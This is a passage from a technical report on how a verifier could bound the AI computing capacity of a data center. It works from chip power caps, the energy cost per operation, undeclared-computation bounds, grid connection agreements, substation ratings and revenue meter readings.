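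That gain depends heavily on the 360 watts per chip counted for the other parts. They probably draw less at a low cap, because fans slow down and processors do less when the chips run cooler and slower. If they drew only the 160 watts per chip estimated for the idle server, capping would raise the limit by about 60 percent, to roughly 150,000 full-speed H100s. A verifier who has not measured the servers under a cap should use a limit near 150,000.

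The gain also varies between chips. The H200 has the same computing cores as the H100 but faster memory, and it gets more performance from its last few hundred watts. By the same calculation, its gain is at most 5 percent for text generation and 3 percent for image training.

Some Blackwell GPUs slow abruptly once the power cap falls low enough. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a model answering one request at a time ran equally fast at every cap from 400 to 600 watts, then slowed by a factor of 3.1 at 300 watts. With four requests arriving per second, however, the 300-watt cap used the least energy per word. Measurements of how a power cap affects one chip or job therefore do not reliably predict its effect on another.

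Operators have commercial reasons to cap their chips' power, so a verifier should expect to find power caps at honest sites. Ardestani and colleagues project that lowering a GB200's cap from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would reduce its speed by 5 percent and its power by 17 percent. Meta planned for a cap of 960 watts, at which its 150-megawatt site had power for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and about 11 percent more total throughput. Measurements after installation showed enough spare power to raise the cap to 1,020 watts, which made the GPUs 2 to 3 percent faster.

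### More computing from the same power

Under a fixed power limit, replacing chips can increase compute much more than capping their power. Meta's planners calculated that their site could power 108,000 H100s at 700 watts each or 86,000 GB200s at 960 watts each. The GB200s would train models 1.9 times as fast as the H100s.

For future clusters whose chips are unknown, Epoch AI assumes that operations per watt grow 1.26-fold a year, which would double the computing available from a fixed power supply in three years. Scher and Thiergart cite 1.6-fold annual growth, which would quadruple it over the same period.

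Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, shows what this could mean at one site. It puts the data center at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. That is 1.7 times the power and 4.5 times the computing. Each building adds the same amount of power, so the change in efficiency is easy to see:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power added | H100-equivalents added | IT power per H100-equivalent |
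|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 1.98 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 1.65 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 0.71 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 0.20 kW |

Epoch AI estimated all of these figures from satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings, and the availability and efficiency of chips. It believes the site uses four models of Google's TPU, from the v5e to the v7. Across the first three buildings, estimated efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year, in line with the faster of the two trends. The estimates for the last two buildings are much less certain because their plots were cleared but empty in May 2026, and the projection depends on the chips that Google will install there in 2028.

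The projection keeps the older chips in the first three buildings, but the power supply doesn't require this, so an upper bound has to allow for their replacement. With the chips projected for Building 5, today's 237 megawatts would support about 1.2 million H100-equivalents without any new construction, six times the present estimate of 199,000. An agreement to hold the site at 199,000 would have to lower the site's power limit to about 39 megawatts.

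## How much computation an energy total can rule out

Rules on AI training often set their thresholds in operations instead of chips. A US executive order in force from 2023 to 2025 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes a limit of 10²⁴. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the period gives a ceiling on operations, and a site's energy record might give a lower one. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much lower the energy-based ceiling would be for a verifier with an error-free meter.

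### Energy per operation

Their model splits a chip's power into two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

- P is the chip's power draw.
- F is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second.
- r is the energy each operation uses, in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule.
- P₀ is the overhead, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing.

Because r varies a great deal, a verifier can't calculate the number of operations by subtracting the overhead from the energy total and dividing by a single value of r. An A100 that averages 250 watts uses 900 kilojoules in an hour. That is enough for 4.1 × 10¹⁷ operations at 2.19 pJ per operation, overhead included, or 8.2 × 10¹⁷ at 1.10 pJ. Kimpson and colleagues measured both values on the same chip, doing the same kind of calculation in the same number format.

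The variation comes from the way transistors use energy. Switching power is α × C × V² × f, where C is the electrical capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. If the chip completes N operations per cycle, it performs N × f operations per second. Dividing power by operations gives:

r = α × C × V² / N

The clock speed cancels out, so slowing a chip down reduces the switching energy of an operation only if it lets the chip run at a lower voltage.

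The number format has by far the largest effect on r. An 8-bit multiplier contains much less circuitry than a 32-bit one, and the chip can complete more of the smaller operations per cycle. In the A100 tests, with data and memory use held fixed, the most energy-intensive format used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least. The method of calculation matters too. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compares two ways of multiplying matrices of 32-bit numbers on Nvidia's GB200. The ordinary method drew less power than one that used the chip's 16-bit units, but it took more than twice as long. For large matrices the 16-bit method was about 40 percent more power efficient, so the ordinary method used more energy overall.

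The energy per operation also depends on the data, because a circuit uses switching energy only when a bit changes. On the A100, the choice of data changed it by a factor of 1.88. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports that the energy depends less on the values in a matrix than on how they change from one row or column to the next. The data can also affect speed on newer hardware. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that one kind of matrix multiplication on a B300 took 39 percent less time with all-zero weights than with random ones. They suspect that the random data pushed the chip to its power limit and slowed its clock, but they didn't record the power.

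Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. This difference had only a 4 percent effect in the A100 tests, because a large matrix multiplication performs many operations on each number it fetches. Text generation performs far fewer per number, so the effect is probably much larger.

Voltage is the one factor that Kimpson and colleagues could not measure, because their computing cluster didn't let users set the clock. They assumed voltage varies by about 10 percent either side of one volt, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) did control the clock in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, where they trained language models on H100s and GB200s by having each model generate answers and learn from the answers' scores. In the best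 case, a lower clock setting cut the chips' energy use by 28 percent for the same amount of training and slowed the work by less than half a percent. Some of that saving came from chips waiting for others to finish. Where the same chips both generated the answers and learned from them, the saving was 5 to 12 percent.

As with power caps, lowering the clock speed doesn't always save energy. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports U-shaped energy curves for an A100 generating text at different clock speeds, so even a verifier who knows that a chip ran slowly can't assume that it ran efficiently.

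### Deriving the largest undeclared computation

Suppose an operator declares a number of operations, D, and the verifier has confirmed by some other method that they ran, in the number format declared. The energy total then consists of the declared operations, any undeclared ones and the overhead. An honest site could have used as much as r_high for each declared operation, with its overhead at the maximum, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that level. But the declared work may have used only r_low per operation, and the overhead may have been at its minimum. A safe bound has to treat the whole difference as energy available for undeclared work:

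undeclared operations ≤ (D × (r_high − r_low) + ΔE) / u

Here ΔE is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead energy, and u is the least energy an undeclared operation can add to the total. The formula resembles the earlier bound on undeclared chips, where the uncertainty was in each declared chip's power draw.

Kimpson and colleagues express the result as a fraction, β, of the machine's capacity. They define capacity as the number of operations the machine would complete over the whole period at its published peak speed in the declared number format. If the declared work fills a share h of that capacity, then:

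energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / u + ΔP / (u × F_max)

ΔP is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power, and F_max is the peak speed.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up a share h of the period, so at most 1 − h is left. The undeclared work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and g is the ratio of the two peak speeds:

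capacity limit = (1 − h) × g

β is the smaller of the two limits. It can exceed 1, because capacity counts operations in the declared format and undeclared operations in another format may be faster.

For an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, r_low is 1.10 pJ and r_high is 2.19 pJ. An undeclared operation on 8-bit integers adds at least 0.51 pJ, and the overhead band is 41.2 watts. The chip's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion in the 8-bit one, so g is 2. These values give:

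| Declared share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

Each declared operation adds uncertainty, so the energy limit rises as declared work increases, while the spare capacity shrinks. The two are equal when declared work is 42 percent of capacity, where β reaches its maximum of 1.16. Over one day, an A100 has a 16-bit capacity of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. If 1.1 × 10¹⁹ are declared, a perfect meter could not rule out another 3.1 × 10¹⁹ undeclared operations.

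That worst case is close to ordinary practice. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around 50 percent of a chip's theoretical peak, and at that level β is still 1.0. The calculation treats a chip running continuously at half its peak speed as having half its capacity unused, because it bases the capacity limit on published peak speeds. Real programs don't reach those speeds. The fastest speeds Kimpson and colleagues achieved were 247 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format and 308 trillion in the 8-bit format. Using these instead of the published figures lowers β to 0.91.

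The figure of 1.16 also assumes that declared work, undeclared work and overhead can all use as little energy as possible in the same period, which may be impossible. Nevertheless, the researchers constructed a test showing that at least 0.41 of the machine's capacity could go undetected on a real A100.

### The experiments and their limits

The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ comes from 60 tests, covering every combination of five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six kinds of data. In each test, the chip multiplied matrices of 2,048 rows and columns for about 1.5 seconds. The matrix size determines exactly how many operations each multiplication takes (about 17 billion), so the energy per operation could be calculated directly from the energy used. Across all the formats, it ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ. The calculation of β uses only the 16-bit results because it assumes that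 the verifier has checked the declared format.

For the overhead, the researchers recorded the chip's idle power in five states, from a cold card with no program loaded to a card that had just finished a heavy job. Idle power ranged from 63 to 96 watts. Allowing for 5 percent sensor error at each end widened this range to a span of 41.2 watts.

A third experiment measured how much energy one more operation adds. The researchers ran a fixed job in a ten-second window, added different amounts of extra work, and fitted a straight line to the energy totals. The slope was 0.53 pJ per operation for 8-bit integers and 0.77 pJ for 16-bit numbers. The bound uses the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given figures 0.26 to 0.39 pJ higher, because it also counts overhead that the chip would have drawn without the extra operations. Overestimating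 u makes β too low, which is the wrong direction of error for an upper bound.

The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros. It is a safe minimum, but useful work probably uses more energy.

All of these figures describe one type of chip, the A100. Repeated measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 or 3 percent, but differences between chip generations are much larger. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compares Nvidia's B200 with the H100 at generating text within the same time limits. The B200 used 35 percent less energy in the median case, but individual results ranged from 53 percent more to 82 percent less.

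Newer chips also have faster small number formats. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture*, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured a B200 at about 1,930 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit one. That is a ratio of 4, compared with 2 in the A100 calculation. Using the higher ratio in the formula while keeping the A100's energy figures raises β from 1.16 to 1.56. The B200's actual β could be higher or lower, because nobody has published the matching energy measurements.

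The β of 1.16 is probably too low because the tests didn't control the chip's clock. The chip's software kept the clock between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz during the main tests, so the declared range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ leaves out most of the effect of voltage. If the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 raised the top of the range to 3.29 pJ, β would be about 1.45.

The energy readings came from a counter inside the chip, for which Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure. A verifier would use a meter on the power cable instead. That meter would have its own error and would also register conversion losses and cooling, both of which vary, so the overhead band would widen and β would rise with it. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend the formula to a whole data center, where the operator also decides how to divide the declared work among the chips.

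### What further knowledge is worth

A verifier who knows more about the site can narrow the ranges in the formula. Kimpson and colleagues add one piece of knowledge at a time, so each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Change in the formula | β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | Declared range shrinks from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
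| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a measured language-model layer | u rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout | Overhead band shrinks from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure its energy use instead of assuming a broad range. Some error remains because the verifier's hardware differs from the operator's. The 0.05 pJ figure for this error is an assumption, informed by the small differences between A100s of the same type. For hardware from different makers, Kimpson and colleagues suggest an illustrative 0.2 pJ, which would leave β at 0.54.

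This step is demanding for the operator. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the operator would make available the training code, the data and saved copies of the model from different points in training. The verifier would pick pairs of consecutive copies at random and repeat the training between them to check that the earlier copy leads to the later one. For a model already in service, the verifier would regenerate a sample of its answers to users, so the operator would have to store prompts that may be private. These checks would run on a small cluster that both parties had inspected and secured, to keep the code, data and models from leaking. Training results vary between runs and between kinds of chip, so the verifier would also have to decide how much deviation to accept.

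The verifier would also need to know the clock speed at which the original work ran, since voltage depends on it. Without that, repeating the work gains almost nothing, and β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues name three possible sources for this information: the chip could report its clock speed in a way the verifier can trust, the site could lock its clocks as a matter of policy, or a sensor near the rack could pick up the clock's electromagnetic signal. None is ready for use, so the reduction from 1.16 to 0.34 is a reason to develop such a method but not something a verifier can count on yet.

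The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, depends on which computations the verifier wants to rule out. The researchers took one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted most of its arithmetic to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text. Each operation added at least 2.53 pJ, about five times the energy of multiplying zeros. A verifier can use that figure only for undeclared work of a similar kind. The researchers tested two configurations of a single layer and do not claim that all useful computation uses as much energy.

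They also consider a verifier concerned only with undeclared training in 16-bit numbers, on the grounds that nobody can train a leading model in 8-bit integers. With this assumption and no re-running, β is 0.66 instead of 1.16. The assumption is reasonable for an A100 but weaker for newer chips, which support 8-bit floating-point formats that work for training. Tao and colleagues used one such format on B300s in a training setup for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters.

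The final step lowers β to 0.059 because a chip that has been working throughout the period can't have the idle draw of a cold one. Overhead still accounts for about 70 percent of what remains. If a trusted on-site sensor measured overhead directly, leaving only the sensor's own error, β would fall to 0.030.

Because β is a fraction of capacity, even a small β can represent a large amount of computation. In 30 days, 10,000 A100s could perform 8.1 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations. If the figures for a single chip held for all of them, a β of 1.16 would leave room for 9.4 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, more than nine times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. A β of 0.059 would leave room for 4.8 × 10²³, about half the limit, and undeclared operations at that rate would exceed the limit in a little over two months. A fixed limit on operations is therefore harder to enforce by energy accounting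 at larger sites or over longer periods.

### Other uses of the same meter

All of these calculations count the operations that the hardware performs, while an operator may declare only those that the training method requires. The two counts differ because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An honest site could then appear to have used too much energy, so the verifier and the operator must agree on which operations count.

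Baker and colleagues describe another approach that avoids converting energy into operations. The verifier uses power meters only to record how many hours the chips were active, then uses a high estimate of the declared work's efficiency to calculate the fewest hours it could have taken. Suppose the declared operations amount to 42 percent of what the chips could do at peak speed, and that kind of work can't run at more than 60 percent of peak. The declared work must then have occupied the chips for at least 70 percent of the time, which leaves at most 30 percent for anything else instead of 58. In the A100 example, this lowers the capacity limit at that level of use from 1.16 to 0.60. The worst case is then a site with less declared work, about 32 percent of capacity, where β is 0.94.

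The drawback is that an honest operator may run its work less efficiently than the verifier assumes. If the chips in this example were busy the whole time at 42 percent of peak, the operator would have to explain 30 percent of their hours even though it had hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier base its estimate on the efficiency operators can achieve in practice and help less efficient operators reach that level. If the estimate is too low, the verifier would attribute more hours to the declared work than it took, so to set a safe limit the verifier must know the best efficiency anyone could reach.

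A power record can also help identify the kind of work a site is doing, because training on many chips makes the power rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that, on simulated data-center power, detected at least 96 percent of training runs the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The method does not measure how much computation a run involves.

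## Grid connections, substations and meters as records of a site's limit

Every bound so far has assumed that the site's power supply is known. In practice, the verifier has to determine it, and three utility records can help. The utility's service agreement states how much power the site is allowed to draw, the substation equipment ratings indicate how much it could draw, and the billing meter readings show how much it did draw. These figures can easily differ by a factor of two at a single site.

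### The load a utility has agreed to serve

A grid connection begins with a load request, in which a developer tells the utility how many megawatts a site will need and by when. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and transformers can carry the load, and list the upgrades it would require. If the developer accepts the cost and schedule, the two sides sign an agreement that sets the interconnection capacity. The utility then energizes the site in stages, as it finishes its upgrades and the developer finishes its buildings.

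The agreement may therefore state a capacity that the site won't reach for years. Suppose a developer signs for 300 megawatts, with 100 available in the first year and the rest in the fifth. At 1.06 kilowatts per chip and no overhead, the contract figure would allow 283,000 H100s, but the equipment energized in the first year could run only 94,000. A verifier who knows the current stage can use the lower figure, as long as someone would notice the next stage being switched on.

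In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put the average time from project approval to running chips in the United States at about 24 months, and note that the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. Companies that own transmission lines in PJM, the grid region that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois, told federal regulators that many data centers then open with loads far below those they reach after expanding.

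Load requests are a much poorer guide than signed agreements, because a developer can ask for power in several places and build in only one. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the load under study by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, rose from just under 72 gigawatts to over 200 in 11 months. By June 2026 the queue was more than five times the highest demand ERCOT had ever recorded, and much of it is unlikely to be built, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026). The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) quotes an earlier ERCOT forecast of 130 to 150 gigawatts of growth by 2030, which is about a third of the June 2026 queue.

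The capacity in a signed connection agreement can be too low to serve as an upper bound, because the site has only promised to stay within it and the wires may be able to carry more. It works as a limit only if a protective relay disconnects the site above the agreed load, or if someone reads the meter and acts on an excess. Some agreements combine a firm capacity with an additional amount that the grid operator may interrupt when the system is short of power. An upper bound has to include both, because the interruptible part is available most of the time. If a site has its own power plant, the agreement limits only what the site takes from the grid.

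### Rules for large loads in the United States

Until recently, US grid operators had few rules specifically for customers of this size. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, moved to change that in six regions. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) lists the six orders, which went to PJM and the operators in California, New England, New York, the Midwest and the central plains.

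The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), preliminarily found that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable because they lacked clear provisions for large loads. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak load of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The definition counts all of a site's connection points together, as a verifier would have to. It excludes loads that share a connection with a power plant, which FERC is handling in a separate case.

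Several of the rules that FERC asked PJM to consider would produce useful records. Applicants would disclose any similar pending requests for the same project. Studies would take no more than 60 to 90 days. Once connected, customers would supply hourly forecasts and live load data, and PJM could disconnect them remotely in an emergency. FERC was also concerned that PJM's rules did not specify the controls that might be needed to keep a customer within its agreed draw. Without such controls, the agreed figure does not physically limit how much power the customer draws.

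These rules are not yet settled. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By November 19 five grid operators had filed reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM's version would study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

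The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central plains, already has such rules. FERC approved them in January 2026 and describes them in the PJM order. A customer that counts as a "high impact large load" must send the operator live load data, allow remote disconnection, and change its draw by no more than 20 megawatts a minute unless told otherwise. It may not take power without the appropriate transmission service. The utility installs a phasor measurement unit or similar equipment at the customer's expense to record fast changes that ordinary grid sensors would miss. In June 2026 FERC approved an interruptible service that these customers can use for up to seven years while they wait for new power plants or lines. During those years a site's firm capacity could be well below what it draws on an ordinary day.

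Texas regulates most of its own grid. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers new or expanded connections where a site's total load would exceed 75 megawatts, and lets the state's utility commission set a lower threshold. The developer must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show that it controls the land, and put up money for the transmission lines. It must also tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. According to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*, the commission published a draft of the detailed rule in March 2026. In June it approved a process in which the grid operator, ERCOT, studies these projects in batches, with the first batch's transmission plan due in fall 2027.

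Two provisions of the Texas law would especially help a verifier. A developer that has posted security for each megawatt gets the money back as it meets milestones for adding load and keeps operating, so the refunds would leave a dated record of how much of the contracted load had appeared. The law also requires large customers to disclose backup generators that can together serve at least half of the site's demand. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can have the utility order such a site to switch to its generators or cut its load, so a sudden fall in the meter reading at that time doesn't prove that the chips stopped.

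Outsiders can't get these files just by asking. Under the Texas law, ERCOT may obtain whatever the utility has collected to check compliance with the standards, but customer-specific information stays confidential and exempt from public-records requests. PJM publishes a list of transmission projects with their cost and main purpose, but FERC found that the list doesn't identify which projects serve large loads. FERC wants PJM to add that information so that state regulators can assign the costs. It would also help analysts find large sites, but it wouldn't show how much power they use.

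All of these rules leave out smaller sites, which can still hold many chips:

| Rule | Status | Threshold | H100s below the threshold, at 1.06 kW and no overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's suggested definition for PJM | Preliminary, June 2026 | 50 MW, above 69 kV | 47,000 |
| Southwest Power Pool | Approved January 2026 | 50 MW above 69 kV | 47,000 |
| | | 10 MW at or below 69 kV | 9,400 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Law since 2025 | 75 MW | 71,000 |

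Grid operators chose these thresholds to protect the grid. A treaty that required much smaller clusters to be declared would need utilities to report on many more customers, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

### What a substation can carry

Transformers give a limit that doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. Their makers rate them in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which is voltage multiplied by current. The current heats the windings even when part of it delivers no net energy, as happens when voltage and current rise and fall out of step. The power factor is the share that does deliver energy:

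megawatts = MVA × power factor

A 100-MVA transformer can deliver 95 megawatts at a power factor of 0.95 and 100 megawatts at a power factor of 1. Modern server power supplies usually keep a data center's power factor close to 1, and an upper bound should assume exactly 1.

Large transformers often have several ratings on their nameplates. A transformer rated 60/80/100 MVA can carry 60 MVA with the oil and air circulating naturally, 80 with a first set of fans running, and 100 with all its fans or pumps on. An analyst who recorded only the first number would miss 40 percent of the capacity.

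Utilities also build in spare units. A substation's firm rating is the load it can still carry after its largest transformer fails. For two equal transformers that is half of the total, and for three it is two thirds. Consider a substation with three of the 60/80/100-MVA units, all serving one data center:

| Assumption | Power | H100s at 1.06 kW and no overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, no fans, power factor 0.95 | 114 MW | 108,000 |
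| Two units, full cooling, power factor 0.95 (firm rating) | 190 MW | 179,000 |
| Three units, full cooling, power factor 1 | 300 MW | 283,000 |
| Three units, full cooling, 20% overload | 360 MW | 340,000 |

The firm rating is the best basis for an estimate. A company with billions of dollars of chips in a building normally wants them to keep running when a transformer fails, so it plans for a load of no more than 190 megawatts. But the owner can choose to accept less reliability, so an upper bound has to count all three transformers. With all three healthy, the substation can deliver 300 megawatts for as long as the owner accepts the risk of losing part of the load. An AI developer may accept that risk more readily than a hospital or a bank would, because a training run can restart from a saved copy.

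The upper bound also has to include a spare transformer left unconnected in the yard, unless inspectors have confirmed that it has no cables or switchgear and would notice if either were added. Connecting it would take a crew some time, but that delay matters little in an agreement that lasts for years.

The overload in the last row is harder to judge. Transformers can exceed their ratings for hours because their large mass of oil and metal heats up slowly, and the main harm is faster aging of the insulation. A verifier concerned with training runs that last weeks can mostly ignore these brief overloads. But ratings also assume a fairly warm day, and a transformer can carry something like 15 percent more, without extra aging, when the air is 20 degrees Celsius cooler. In a cold climate that margin might last all winter, so the bound should include it.

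Some effects instead reduce the load a transformer can carry. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (Dhakal, Chamana et al., 2026) discusses how power electronics distort the current, which adds heat and can force engineers to run a transformer below its rating. A verifier should not lower the upper bound for this without measurements from the site, since better filters could restore the lost capacity.

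The transformers may not be the tightest limit. Power passes through a line, a circuit breaker, a transformer and a set of cables in turn, each with its own rating. The lowest rating limits equipment in series, so a verifier with documents for only one link still has a valid bound. If there are parallel paths, their ratings add up, and a verifier who misses one will get a false bound. If the three transformers in the example depended on a single line that could carry 250 megawatts, the limit would be 250 megawatts, but a second line would remove that limit.

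Substations can also serve other customers. Dhakal and colleagues expect the largest campuses to have their own substations, but they expect a substantial share of near-term growth to come from distribution systems that data centers share with homes and businesses. The transformer rating of a shared substation is an upper bound on the combined power draw of all its customers. To get a tighter bound for the data center, the verifier would have to subtract the least power the other customers could be using.

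Either the utility or the data center may own the substation, and the owner keeps the drawings and test reports. Inspectors can also read the transformers' nameplates on site. Satellite images can show the number of transformers and their approximate size, but a rating inferred from size is an estimate that may be too high or too low.

### What the meter adds

A revenue meter, the one the utility uses for billing, is by far the most accurate of these records. Its accuracy class is the largest error, as a percentage of the reading, that the standard allows under normal conditions and at all but light loads. The common classes for large customers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. At a site drawing 100 megawatts, they correspond to these errors:

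| Accuracy class | Largest error at 100 MW | H100s at 1.27 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 kW | 79 |
| 0.2 | 200 kW | 157 |
| 0.5 | 500 kW | 394 |

A meter's accuracy class covers only the meter. Instrument transformers first scale a transmission line's voltage and current down to levels the meter can safely take, and they add their own errors. In the United States, the transformers used for billing are usually class 0.3. If a class 0.2 meter and its voltage and current transformers all erred by the maximum in the same direction, the total error would be about 0.8 percent. At 100 megawatts that is 800 kilowatts, enough to power 630 H100s. The errors are unlikely to align this way, but an upper bound should allow for it until someone has tested the whole metering chain.

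Converting the reading to a number of chips introduces much larger errors than the meter does. At 100 megawatts, using an H100 server's measured peak instead of its rated power adds 16,000 chips, about a hundred times the error of a class 0.2 meter. The allowance for cooling matters just as much. Dhakal and colleagues describe a modeling study of a 10-megawatt data center that cites an estimate of 60 percent for the share of energy used by IT equipment. In the study's own simulation of a peak moment, the server room took about 85 percent of the power. Those shares of a 100-megawatt reading would leave 60 or 85 megawatts for computing, a difference of nearly 20,000 H100s at 1.27 kilowatts each. A separate meter on the IT circuits would therefore improve the count far more than replacing a class 0.5 meter with a class 0.1 meter.

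Meters for large customers usually also store interval data, the energy used in each period of, say, 15 minutes. A year of 15-minute readings has about 35,000 entries, compared with 12 monthly bills. The readings show the peak used to set demand charges. They can also show when new equipment started up, because the load steps upward, which a monthly bill might not reveal. Suppose an operator declares that it switched on 10,000 H100s in March, and the load rises by 20 megawatts and stays there. At the servers' rated power and a PUE of 1.2, the new chips would account for about 15 megawatts. The other 5 might come from other new machines or heavier use of the old ones, so the step would be a reason to ask the operator about the difference.

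Before trusting a reading, a verifier needs to know that no electricity bypasses the meter. This requires a wiring diagram of the site, a walk along its boundary to check the diagram, and a list of every connection point, including temporary supplies for construction. On-site generators need their own meters. Batteries need meters that record charging and discharging separately, or the two can partly cancel in the total.

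The meter's scaling also needs checking. An installer has to enter the ratio of the current transformers into the meter, and a wrong entry distorts every later reading by the same factor. If the transformers have a ratio of 3,000 to 5 but the meter is set for 2,000 to 5, a load of 100 megawatts appears as 67. The missing 33 megawatts could run 26,000 H100s. A technician can find such a mistake by clamping an independent instrument around the cables, or by comparing the main meter with the sum of the downstream meters.

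After the inspection, the installation has to stay as the inspectors left it. Seals on the meter and the instrument-transformer cabinets would show whether anyone had opened them, and regular calibration would catch drift. The verifier should receive the interval data straight from the meter, time-stamped and digitally signed, because a spreadsheet from the operator could contain errors that no test of the meter would find. The utility's copy of the data is a useful cross-check. Utilities have their own financial reason to measure accurately, since at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 0.5 percent error at a 100-megawatt site is worth about $220,000 a year.

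Even a perfect meter reading covers only past electricity use. To bound what the site could do next month, the verifier has to rely on the substation's capacity or receive readings often enough to react in time.

### How much of their capacity data centers use

Nobody has published meter readings for a large sample of US data centers, so what is known about how much of their capacity they use comes mostly from models. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, November 2026) is the most detailed study, covering 403 very large sites. The researchers started with 675 sites in a commercial database and kept those whose building size they could establish, using maps and satellite images to check the buildings. The database gave a power capacity for 397 of the 403 sites, and a statistical model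 estimated the other six. The average capacity was 39.9 megawatts.

Capacity in this study means the most that a site's electrical equipment can deliver, including power for cooling. Guidi and colleagues explain why average use falls below it: designers size the equipment for the worst cooling conditions, then add a safety margin and room for more computers. To get annual electricity use, they multiplied each site's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by a single coefficient, the share of capacity the site uses on average. They had no measurements of that share, so they tried four values:

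| Basis for the coefficient | Average use as a share of capacity | Annual electricity, 403 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers, site designed for their rated power | 0.48 | 67.7 TWh |
| Conventional servers, site designed for their measured peak (central case) | 0.58 | 81.8 TWh |
| Average server load applied directly to site capacity | 0.663 | 93.5 TWh |
| Sites with heavy AI use | 0.70 | 98.6 TWh |

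The top figure is 46 percent higher than the bottom one, entirely because of the coefficient. At full capacity all year, the same sites would have used about 141 terawatt-hours (TWh), 1.7 times the central estimate.

The choice of coefficient also changed the study's main result between drafts. An earlier version, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used only 0.663 and reported 93.66 terawatt-hours, or 2.1 percent of US electricity. The published figure is about 82 terawatt-hours, or 1.8 percent, according to Edwards (2026) in *America’s biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*.

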